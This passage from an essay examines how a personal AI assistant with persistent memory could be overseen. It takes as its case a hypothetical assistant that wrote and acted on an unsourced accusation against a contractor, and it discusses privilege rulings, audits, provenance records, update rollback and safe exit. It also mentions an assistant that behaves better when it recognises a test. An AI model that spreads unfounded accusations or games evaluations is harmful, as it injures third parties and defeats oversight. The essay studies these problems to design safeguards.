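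Other courts have also protected users. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* reports that the court in *Morgan v. V2X* treated AI tools as instruments, not third parties. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court applied privilege to someone's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

Lawyers disagree about *Heppner*. Curl and Kshirsagar call the ruling flawed in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026) and think it would deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) compares AI chats to a lawyer's searches in legal databases, which can also reveal strategy to an outside company. Courts did not hold that such searches waived privilege. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff on the ground that people talk with an AI but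 not with a database.

Part of the *Heppner* ruling has little to do with AI. As Perkins Coie points out, notes that a client makes without a lawyer's direction don't count as work product under the ruling, even if the client writes them by hand. The same would apply to notes that Otto wrote in his notebook without a lawyer's direction.

None of these decisions would help Ana much. Even the Michigan judge protected the plaintiff's thoughts only because she was preparing a lawsuit. Ana's messages to her clients were ordinary business, so the contractor's lawyers could probably demand the relevant ones.

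People's conversations can also end up in lawsuits that have nothing to do with them. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January. Removing those details helps, but Clowes and colleagues point out that a company can still use anonymous records to train a system that manipulates the people who produced them.

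Providers sometimes resist disclosure. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that OpenAI fought to keep secret the conversations of a person who killed eight people in British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government were suing the company. A provider being sued may be protecting its users' privacy, but it also has an interest in hiding evidence that could be used against it.

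### Who could look

The user, the provider, an independent auditor and a court would each see different things, and running the model on the user's own machine changes what they can see.

| Overseer | With a hosted model | With a model on the user's machine | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Whatever entries and summaries the provider shows | All the files, including the weights, though reading the weights tells them little | May be at fault, and could delete evidence |
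| Provider | The memory it stores, and both the old and the new weights | Nothing, unless the software reports back | May be at fault, and profits from the data |
| Independent auditor | What the user and the provider agree to show | What the user agrees to show | Usually can't insist |
| Court | What it orders either of them to produce | What it orders the user to produce, or lets the police seize | Acts after the harm, and may see far more than it needs |

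Ana is the least intrusive overseer, since she can't invade her own privacy, but she is unlikely to read everything. Frazier and Joseph worry that auditing one's own digital memory could become "a new form of personal administration". They also ask whether a colleague, a spouse or a platform could add entries to it without the user's knowledge.

A local model prevents the provider from reading Ana's conversations or changing the model overnight. It also leaves the best evidence about the accusation with the person who has the most reason to get rid of it. A court could still reach that evidence, since the FBI found Heppner's documents in his home. But a local model might undermine one of Rakoff's arguments, because no privacy policy would let a company read the conversations. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public AI tools among the questions that *Heppner* left open.

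An auditor would be most useful if neither Ana nor the provider controlled it. Clowes and colleagues mention data trusts, in which a trusted third party looks after people's data in their interest. A trust could hold a sealed copy of Ana's memory and answer a court's specific questions about it. This would spare her a general search, but it would create another copy that someone could steal.

### Inspecting without reading everything

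An investigator often doesn't need to know what an entry says. Suppose the software attached a short record to each one:

entry = [content, who wrote it, messages it relied on, model version, date, confirmed by Ana?]

The investigator could leave the content of the false entry sealed and still see that the assistant wrote it, that it wasn't based on any message and that Ana never confirmed it. The software should log which messages were in the model's context when it wrote the entry, since the model's later account could be wrong.

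Behavioural tests can reveal even less about Ana. An auditor could send her laptop a program that runs 300 invented client emails through a copy of the assistant. The copy would use her real memory but couldn't send anything, and the program would report only how many replies accused somebody without a source.

Suppose the answer is none. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean replies would be

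0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the auditor could be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. That is less comforting than it sounds. If the assistant sends 200 messages a week, a rate just under 1% would still allow almost two unfounded accusations every week. To rule out more than about one a year, the auditor would need roughly 30,000 clean replies, which is feasible for a program but not for a person. The invented emails would also have to resemble real ones, and an assistant that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

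A provider could look for a fault across all its customers with a survey method called randomised response. Each laptop checks whether its memory contains an accusation without a source, and then flips a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth. On tails it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If p is the share of laptops that really have such an entry, then

share reporting "yes" = ½p + ¼

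If 27% report "yes", the estimate of p is 4%, which with 10,000 laptops would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The provider would learn that its product had a problem but very little about Ana. If her laptop reported "yes", the chance that it really had such an entry would rise only from 4% to 11%. The laptop would have to give the same answer every time, because otherwise the provider could ask every day and average out the coin flips.

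The contractor already knows that Ana's assistant accused him. These tests can help prevent future accusations, but his complaint requires someone to look at a particular entry.

### Limiting entries and reversing updates

An assistant that writes down less about people leaves less to inspect. Frazier and Joseph suggest that users could put whole subjects off limits, such as health, money or politics. Such limits can also harm users. In their example, an agent that has forgotten its user's peanut allergy orders a spring roll with peanut sauce, and the user ends up in hospital.

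A narrower limit would suit Ana better. The assistant could note that an invoice covers ten days and link to the invoice, but it would need Ana's confirmation before writing that the contractor is dishonest. Its guesses about Ana herself could expire after a few months. Clowes and colleagues imagine a dieter whose AI remembers their old habits and keeps showing them takeaway offers. Ana might have a similar problem if the guesses never expired.

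Updates are harder to handle, because refusing one can also do harm. Clowes and colleagues discuss an app that supplies facts about women's basketball and turns out to have a bug. Fixing the bug changes what users believe, but if the company leaves it in, it would be knowingly misinforming them. To ask for consent first, the company has to know how to contact its users, which makes them less anonymous. If a user says no, the app may stop working or become easy to hack.

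Some of this is avoidable. The notice can appear on the device, so the company needn't know whose device it is. Urgent security fixes can be installed immediately, but after a change to the weights, the AI could lose permission to send unreviewed messages until Ana has seen the notice. The provider could keep the old weights available for, say, 90 days, so that Ana can go back to them and investigators can compare the two models. The software should also save a copy of the memory just before the update, because restoring the old weights won't undo what the new model has written to it.

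This is much weaker than treating every update as brain surgery. It seems strong enough for Ana, who never had a good claim to the weights, but perhaps not for someone who relies on an implant to move or speak.

Deleting the false entry needn't count as tampering with Ana's mind either. Carter worries about covert manipulation, whereas a court could save a sealed copy of the entry as evidence, then tell Ana exactly what it was removing.

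### A safe way to stop

Ana may decide to give up the assistant, or a court may take it away. If she has relied on it for years, she might no longer remember her clients' preferences or how to word a difficult email. Clowes and colleagues describe an architect whose sense of her own abilities depends on her design software, and who might lose a vital part of herself without it.

They also imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to depend on it. The company then wants to redesign the app for millions of others and can't afford to maintain the prototype. Abandoning the first users would bring the greater overall benefit, but it would violate a strict duty not to damage anyone's mind. A company could avoid much of this dilemma by setting aside money for the first users before the trial starts.

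Moving to a competitor might be easier for Ana than stopping altogether, if she can take her memory with her. Frazier and Joseph note that companies may claim to own what their systems have inferred about a customer. Even if the memory transfers, its meaning can change. One agent's note that the user prefers emails that get quickly to the point might become "ignores email niceties" in another. Frazier and Joseph suggest letting the old agent answer the new one's questions, but a company could train its agents to answer poorly.

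To leave the assistant carefully, Ana would first end its power to act by withdrawing its access to her accounts. She would then keep the archive in a form she can search without the model. She could take back her clients one at a time. It would help if she had practised, for instance by doing a week's email herself every few months. If she couldn't manage that week, she would learn how dependent she was while the assistant was still available.

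A court should also distinguish acting from remembering. It could forbid the assistant to send messages but still let Ana search her archive. This would protect her clients and third parties while burdening her much less.

### Letting the person and the AI regulate each other

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, propose treating "AI as Part of Self" and reject the assumption behind most oversight that the AI is an outside system for people to constrain. In their view, the person and the AI form one thinking system, and safety has to come from "co-regulation", in which each limits the other. The person keeps responsibility for goals, values and judgement, while the AI searches for patterns and works out possibilities. The AI should also show where its claims come from, flag uncertainty and prompt the person to check when the stakes are high.

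Gutoreva and colleagues are right that inspecting the AI alone can miss the problem. An assistant might produce reasonable drafts with an occasional error, and Ana might approve all of them without reading. Inspecting the assistant's weights and memory would not reveal her habit. They also argue that AI affects what people notice before they start to deliberate, so asking Ana to approve the final draft may come too late. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework.

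One proposed measurement is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, which is how much knowing one tells us about the other. Suppose Ana and her AI assistant each answer "yes" to half of a series of yes-or-no questions and always agree. The mutual information is then 1 bit per question, the highest possible value. But the value would be the same whether the assistant always followed Ana or Ana always followed the assistant, so it can't show who is in control. The other proposed measurement is how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This is more promising, especially if researchers also record what the person concludes without any suggestion.

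Co-regulation might have prevented the accusation if the assistant had noticed that its entry had no source and waited for Ana to wake up. But the assistant trusted the entry, and Ana didn't know about it. Two partners can't correct a mistake that neither notices. They may also not want to correct one that benefits them both, such as a false accusation that pleases a client.

This account also omits the provider, whose updates can undo whatever balance the person and the AI have reached. An outsider would have to make the provider give notice of updates and keep the old weights.

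Gutoreva and colleagues promise design principles for governance bodies but give auditors and courts no role. They do want justification, sources and warnings of uncertainty, which outsiders could require and test. The contractor needs someone to require and test these because he isn't part of Ana's mind or her assistant's memory. However well Ana and the assistant regulate each other, he can't make them listen to him.
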